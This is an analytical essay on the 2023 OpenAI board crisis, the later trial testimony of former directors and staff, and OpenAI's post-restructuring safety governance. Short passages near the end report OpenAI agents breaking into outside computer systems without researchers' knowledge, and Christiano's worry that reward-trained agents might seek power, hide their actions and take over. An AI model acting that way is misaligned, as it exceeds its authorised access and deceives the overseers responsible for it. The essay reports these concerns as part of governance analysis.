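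In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner discussed the possibility that AI progress will stay "jagged", with systems doing very well at some tasks and badly at others. But she also takes rapid progress seriously. In January 2026, CSET published a report on a workshop about AI companies using their own systems to speed up AI research. Later that year, she wrote in Fortune that an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had exposed a major gap in AI policy.

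### McCauley after OpenAI

McCauley's best-documented move was leaving the board of Effective Ventures UK. In *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, Gledhill (2024) announced on 7 February that McCauley and another trustee, Claire Zabel, would step down within weeks. The entry for *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)* at Companies House, the official British company register, lists McCauley among the directors who have resigned.

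The announcement came less than three months after McCauley left OpenAI, but Gledhill wrote that she and Zabel, the other departing trustee, had originally wanted to leave about a year earlier and had stayed to guide the charity after the collapse of FTX and help find new trustees. If so, McCauley wanted to leave well before the board fired Altman. Farewell notices usually give tactful reasons, and the OpenAI affair may have made her keener to go, but Zabel was leaving at the same time and had no seat on OpenAI's board.

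McCauley has also worked with RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and institutions, lists her as an adjunct senior management scientist there. The entry is undated and also lists her as a board member of Effective Ventures, so it may describe her position before 2024. It is unclear whether she still has the post or what she works on.

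McCauley's main public statements about OpenAI since the firing are her essay with Toner and the video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice reported that she appeared nervous in the deposition and that her testimony was halting at times. Many honest people are nervous when lawyers question them on camera, so this is a poor guide to whether she was telling the truth. But she did not give a series of interviews as Toner did, so she has had little other chance to make an impression.

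### The reaction in November 2023

Most people knew little about either woman when the board fired Altman, and because the board stayed silent, others described them. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, blamed their "religion", and Kevin Scott of Microsoft told colleagues that none of the directors had enough experience of running things. Employees questioned in their letter whether the directors were competent to oversee OpenAI. In early December, Robison wrote about the board's "lesser-known members" and noted that Toner had an unflattering reputation online.

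Some of this criticism was fair. Neither Toner nor McCauley had run a company anywhere near as large as OpenAI, and they had just made a serious accusation without giving an example. But Khosla's remark was about their beliefs, and he could not have known how much those beliefs had affected the decision.

It is harder to establish how much their sex affected the criticism. The headline on Robison's article called Toner "one of the two female OpenAI board members replaced", presumably because many readers would not recognise her name. The settlement removed both women but kept D'Angelo, who had voted the same way. This left a board of three men until OpenAI appointed three women in March 2024.

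D'Angelo had been negotiating a settlement over the weekend, which was reason enough to keep him on the board, and Sutskever also lost his seat. Still, D'Angelo ran a well-known company, and critics who thought the board lacked standing probably found Toner and McCauley easier to dismiss than him.

The hostile language continued into 2024. When Toner described Altman's alleged dishonesty on a podcast that May, Fortune (2024) introduced her as one of the "ringleaders" of a "coup" and called the four directors "plotters". These words suggest a conspiracy against a legitimate ruler, which is odd because the directors were legally responsible for supervising Altman.

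### The reassessment after May 2024

By the time that article came out, events at OpenAI had begun to make the former directors look better. Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned, and Leike had written that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its main priorities (Fortune, 2025). Vox had also revealed that departing employees could lose their shares under the company's exit terms, so the silence of former staff no longer counted against Toner and McCauley.

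Leike's complaint helped the directors less than it seemed to, because he objected to OpenAI's priorities, whereas they had accused Altman of a lack of candour. The departures made the directors look right about safety, but Toner had said in December 2023 that the firing was not about safety. The departures did make it easier to believe that senior people had serious complaints about how Altman ran the company.

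In August Warren and Trahan (2024), two Massachusetts Democrats in Congress, wrote to Altman that OpenAI's "board members and employees have repeatedly warned" that it was sacrificing safety for profit, and asked him about protection for whistleblowers. The legislators almost certainly had Toner and McCauley in mind, though they were simplifying a little, because the two women had made that argument in The Economist rather than when they fired Altman.

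More former employees spoke out. In January 2025, a Fortune article on the departure of another researcher, Steven Adler, described a "chorus of voices" criticising the company. These critics were not necessarily endorsing the firing, but they made Toner's criticism look less like an isolated grievance.

Others did not change their minds. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers still vouched for Altman, based on the WilmerHale review and their own dealings with him. The anonymous reviewer of Toner's podcast interview found no decisive evidence in it.

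Even TIME's flattering profile of Toner paraphrased Taylor and Summers as saying that the review found Altman had not acted improperly. OpenAI's published summary said only that his conduct "did not mandate removal". TIME disclosed a licensing agreement with OpenAI, but the discrepancy more likely came from hurried paraphrasing than from a wish to please the company.

### Why Rosie Campbell signed the letter

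OpenAI's strongest argument against Toner and McCauley had been that nearly all its employees asked for Altman back. Taylor put the figure at more than 95% in his reply to Toner's podcast. In May 2026, a former employee who had signed the request explained why her signature should not count as a vote of confidence.

Rosie Campbell worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, and her last team there studied how to prepare for AGI. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report, she told the jury that she had signed the letter only because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. At the time, she had understood that Altman's return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

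Her reasoning is slightly paradoxical, because she signed a letter threatening the move to Microsoft that she wanted to prevent, but it makes sense if she expected the threat to work. An employee who cared about OpenAI's mission could reasonably prefer having Altman at OpenAI to having its researchers work for Microsoft, where the nonprofit board would have no say.

Campbell was recalling her motives two and a half years later, after leaving OpenAI unhappily, as a witness for its opponent, Musk. But she does not seem to have slanted her evidence much in his favour, since she also said that his company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Her explanation also resembles those of two better-known signatories. Sutskever said he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026), and Murati testified that she had been worried about it "completely blowing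 up", Khaleej Times reported.

These three cannot show how most of the 745 or more signatories felt. Many probably admired Altman, and many had shares to sell. But Taylor's 95% includes both people who wanted Altman back and people who only wanted the company to survive, and nobody asked them which group they were in.

Campbell later became less comfortable with the settlement. She told the jury she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice. At the end of 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, and she left because she saw no suitable work elsewhere in the company. About half her teammates also chose to leave.

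OpenAI's lawyer suggested on cross-examination that developing AI takes huge amounts of computing power, such as Microsoft had supplied. Campbell agreed that commercial products need it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". They disagreed about what OpenAI is for, and her answer will not persuade people who think it has to build AGI itself.

### After the investigation and the trial

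After *The New Yorker*'s investigation in April 2026 and the trial that followed, Toner and McCauley were two witnesses among several, which made it harder to treat their complaints as a private grievance. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* counted McCauley's deposition as one of three "solid punches" that Musk's side had landed on Altman, along with the testimony of Campbell and a governance expert.

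The press had also softened its language. Axios referred to a "failed effort" to oust Altman in its 2025 interview with Toner, and Fortune called it an "unsuccessful attempt" in an account of the trial. The comparison with the "plotters" of 2024 is rough because different journalists wrote these articles.

Most of the trial's audience, however, saw Toner and McCauley as minor figures. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) said the trial was mainly about whether Altman or Musk could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. It concluded that any AI leader would find it hard to claim the moral high ground.

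*Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, a thread on the technology news site Slashdot, discussed the Business Insider report. Commenters argued mainly about which man was worse, and several hoped both would lose. One took up the former directors' evidence, calling Altman a "pathological liar" who would make up who had said what. That resembles Toner's testimony that the board had worried he was "inserting words into other people's mouths". Another defended him as a fairly ordinary chief executive. Anonymous comments are weak evidence of public opinion, but these show how easily people arguing about the case overlooked the directors' own conduct.

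The verdict may also have misled some people, because the jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late. The headline on KTVU's *Live updates* said the jury had sided with Altman over Musk, which was true only of the result.

### Right about Altman, or competent?

Much of the argument over Toner and McCauley comes from confusing whether Altman misled the directors with whether they handled his firing well. Several of the people closest to the affair, and one of the board's firmest defenders, have taken roughly the position that he did mislead them and that they fired him badly.

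| Person | On Altman's honesty | On how the directors acted |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Wrote of a "consistent pattern of lying" | Rushed, because they were inexperienced |
| Mira Murati | "Not always" candid, but she wanted him to stay | Their process could not be trusted |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | Any responsible board would have fired him, if the reporting is right | Made mistakes in how they did it |
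| Satya Nadella | Never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour | "Amateur city" |
| Bret Taylor | Forthcoming with the new board | In good faith |

Taylor is the only one of the five who says anything kind about the directors' conduct. His comment is about their motives rather than their skill, and he rejects their account of events.

People who say that the directors were right about Altman can mean either that he misled people or that the board should have dismissed him for it. Murati agreed with the first claim but not the second. A director who relies on the chief executive for information might reasonably set a stricter standard than an executive who can check his claims herself.

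Toner, McCauley and others have now described specific incidents under oath. Their testimony makes the botched firing much weaker evidence that the charges against Altman were empty, as many people inferred in November 2023. That inference was understandable at the time, because directors with a strong case would normally present it, especially when their staff were about to leave.

Later evidence about Altman does not change how well the board prepared to fire him, though since 2024 it has become more tempting to think it does. Leike's departure, the exit agreements and *The New Yorker*'s interviews may make it more likely that Altman was hard to trust. But even if every claim in Sutskever's memo was true, the directors relied on it without hearing from Altman.

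Judging the directors' competence only by the result would be unfair, because any board would have struggled against a popular chief executive, a pending share sale and Microsoft's offer of jobs. But Campbell should have been one of the easiest employees for them to win over, since she had joined OpenAI for its mission, worked on safety and feared what would happen at Microsoft. She signed the employees' letter after the directors gave her no reason to think that the company could survive without Altman.

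## What does the episode show about safety-minded directors at an AI company?

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor or employee could vote to overrule them, but they still changed course. McCauley testified that they did so once the staff began to side with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the old arrangement, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

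### What each side could threaten

A board can fire a chief executive, but it can't make the other employees work for the successor. This mattered more at OpenAI, where much of the company's value lay in the skills of several hundred people, than it would at a company whose wealth is in mines or factories. California law also makes most promises not to join a competitor unenforceable.

| Party | What it could do | What that would cost it |
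|---|---|---|
| Employees | Leave together | Shares they hoped to sell at a company valuation of about $86 billion |
| Altman and Brockman | Start a competitor | The years they had put into OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Hire the staff, or make computing power harder to get | A very large wage bill and much of its own investment |
| Buyers in the share sale | Walk away | A chance to own part of OpenAI |
| Directors | Refuse to resign or take Altman back | Possibly a company with almost no staff |

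An employee who left alone would have lost money and changed nothing. But if most of the staff left, the shares would be worth little even to those who stayed. Each person therefore needed to believe that the others would go, and the letter to the board gave them reason to. They also needed to believe they had somewhere to go, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

Altman's allies had started on an alternative before that offer. In an interview with the podcast producer Farnam Street, Brockman said they designed a backup company called "Phoenix" at Altman's house the morning after the firing. A new company would have needed money and many computers. Microsoft had both, as well as a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, which would have made it hard for the directors to rebuild the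 company against Microsoft's wishes.

Many employees probably hoped not to carry out their threat to move to Microsoft, because a sale of OpenAI shares under Altman was worth more to them. The directors could have held out. Let *p* be the chance that the staff would really leave, *G* the benefit to the mission of keeping Altman out with the staff in place, and *L* the harm to it if the staff left, with *G* and *L* both measured against taking him back. Holding out was worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

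If the directors thought a collapse would do five times as much harm as Altman's removal would do good, they should have given in once they put the chance of a mass departure above one in six. Nearly every employee had signed the letter, so they could hardly have put it lower. Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission amounts to a claim that the harm from a collapse, *L*, might be small. Directors who believed that could have held out, which may be why the remark alarmed the executives so much.

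The directors still had bargaining power because only they could lawfully appoint a new board. Altman's side had to negotiate with them, and they used that power to keep D'Angelo on the board and secure an investigation.

### What a charity may demand of its chief executive

David Schizer's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* covered what the directors were entitled to but did not address whether they could enforce it. Musk's lawyer, Molo, went through a list of Altman's alleged acts and asked him whether each was consistent with nonprofit customs. Schizer said a board and its chief executive "need to be partnering" to make sure the organisation follows its mission, and called it "a big problem" if the chief executive withholds information, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

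He applied the same standard to safety reviews. He said that if a company's rules require a review, "it needs to happen", and that the process is what matters. Campbell, the former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar point about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. She did not think that model was very risky, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful.

This supports Toner and McCauley's main complaint if the facts Molo asked Schizer to assume are true. But the Mendocino Voice also reported Schizer's opinion that the nonprofit had given up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment, and again in the 2025 restructuring, without adequately evaluating what it got in return. Toner and McCauley were both directors at the time of the 2023 deal, so if he is right, they share the blame for it.

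Randall Jackson, a lawyer for OpenAI, suggested in cross-examination that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to judge what a nonprofit board should do. He had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years, but he had never been an expert witness before. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far.

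Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake in the company was now worth about $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept the nonprofit from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job.

The size of the stake is good evidence against the charge that the restructuring ruined the charity. But it has little to do with the complaint about candour, because a rich charity's directors still need to know whether a model has been through its safety review.

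### The boards that followed

None of the three initial directors after the settlement (Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo) was an AI safety researcher. Three more directors joined with Altman in March 2024. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had far more experience of large organisations than the old board, but they did not fill the gap in safety experience that Campbell had worried about.

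OpenAI responded to that gap mainly with the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the nonprofit. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General gives the committee powers "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

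According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee does not make these routine decisions, so a release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes.

Halting a release is easier to sustain than firing a chief executive. It can be temporary, and it does not force the staff to choose between Altman and the board. If the old directors had been able to hold back GPT-4 Turbo until they saw evidence of a review, they might have settled the dispute over its release without deciding whether Altman was a liar.

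But the committee can stop only what it knows about. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) described incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian version of the same report, added that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. Control over releases may also come too late, since a dangerous model could do harm while OpenAI is still training it or using it internally.

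Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, worried in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* that the committee's members would lack the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. In November 2025 the committee had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff. The public does not know how often, if ever, they have used their power to block a product. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies do not have to publish much.

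The restructuring also gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, the right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. This is strong formal control, but the two boards have almost the same members. By September 2026 nine directors, including Altman, sat on both, according to a comment under the LessWrong forum discussion *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. Aprill thought such directors would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

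If Schizer's analysis is right that dismissing Altman now takes two thirds of the company's non-employee directors, it would need six votes out of eight. In 2023, the three independent directors needed only one insider to join them. A future board would therefore be less likely to fire him on a narrow majority, but a justified dismissal would also be harder. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* quotes a list of the Foundation's directors that includes only D'Angelo from the four who fired Altman. By late 2025, D'Angelo also sat on the safety committee.

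### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the safety researchers whom the old board had considered three years earlier. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advises the US government body that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation announced that in his government job he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

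Christiano joined the board even though he thought that people could lose control of AI "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement could then produce better automated researchers, which would speed up the next improvement.

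He also worried that, because companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, the agents might seek power and hide what they had done. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, though he stressed that these were subjective estimates. He thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

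Two months later he was blunter. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The phrase is loose, so he may not have changed his mind much since September. He also doubted that AI companies had mature enough governance to notice when things were starting to go wrong. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

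That is much stronger than anything in Toner's policy paper, for which Altman reprimanded her. But Christiano was careful to criticise the whole industry, whereas Toner had compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. The Foundation had also praised people who "challenge prevailing assumptions" when it announced his appointment, so it had reason to expect criticism from him.

Toner and McCauley had two of the six votes on the board that controlled OpenAI. Christiano votes on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's, so he would have no vote there on dismissing Altman. Unlike them, he belongs to a committee with an explicit power over releases. He can also evaluate technical claims himself, so he should depend less on one executive's account than the directors did on Murati's.

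Some people in AI safety disliked the appointment. One commenter on LessWrong, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, took it as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies. Another thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and speak less freely in public, while others stayed independent. When asked, Christiano acknowledged that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, including a promise not to disparage the company, and had not said so publicly before. He said he held no OpenAI shares. His November interview makes it harder to argue that the seat has silenced him, but he has not yet shown that he would publicly criticise a particular decision by OpenAI.

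### Are such seats worth having?

Some people conclude from the events of 2023 that a safety-minded director can do little without support from staff and investors. The failed firing is good evidence for this when a director's only power is to dismiss the chief executive. It is weaker evidence about smaller decisions, which employees might accept even if they disagreed. The strongest evidence for this view would be a case in which the committee halted a release, explained why, and still had to back down because staff or investors objected. A halt that lasted even though it seriously hurt the company would be evidence against it.

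Staff opinion may also have changed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Signing a petition is much easier than accepting a delay to one's own product, but a director who wanted to slow a release would probably find more allies than Toner did.

The three wrote to the safety committee in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They denied leaking to the press, said their contacts with outside organisations had been part of their jobs, and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute over their own conduct. But if employees are afraid to speak, the committee has a serious problem, because its directors would be unable to hear from them, as McCauley was in 2023.

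Anthropic may provide another test. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", though even trustees of good character could not stop Anthropic's researchers from leaving.

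The failure in 2023 may also have had more to do with those particular directors than with having safety-minded people on a board. At the trial, witnesses accused the board of following bad legal advice, but experts who spoke to Atkins (2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The directors could have earned more support, for instance by preparing Murati to defend the decision.

Evidence from the people who signed the employees' letter would help settle whether the directors could have won with better preparation. If many signers, like Campbell, mainly feared the company's collapse, then a credible successor and a few documented examples might have persuaded enough of them to stay. If most wanted Altman back regardless of what he had told the board, or cared chiefly about the share sale, better preparation would have made less difference. The directors arguably used a difficult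 but workable power badly, though it is harder to show that they would have won by using it well.

McCauley, by contrast, said in her testimony that OpenAI's failure was a reason for stronger government regulation. If everything "comes down to one CEO making those decisions" while the public good is at stake, she said, "that's very suboptimal". Christiano partly agrees. He wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, but that companies have a lot of power to improve matters on their own.

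The restructuring is the best evidence so far that outsiders can achieve something directors could not. OpenAI first proposed a plan that would have left the nonprofit mainly to give out grants. After a year of reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it accepted one that kept the nonprofit in control. Employees could not have defeated the attorneys general by threatening to move to Microsoft. But the attorneys general had this power because OpenAI was a charity, so they would have much less power over an ordinary AI company.

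The regulators also left decisions about particular models to the safety committee. That counts against the claim that only outside regulation can do the job, because even they relied on directors for part of it. The claim would look stronger if inspectors with access to a company's records regularly found skipped safety reviews that its directors had missed, and weaker if officials kept learning about such things after the fact, as OpenAI's old board did.
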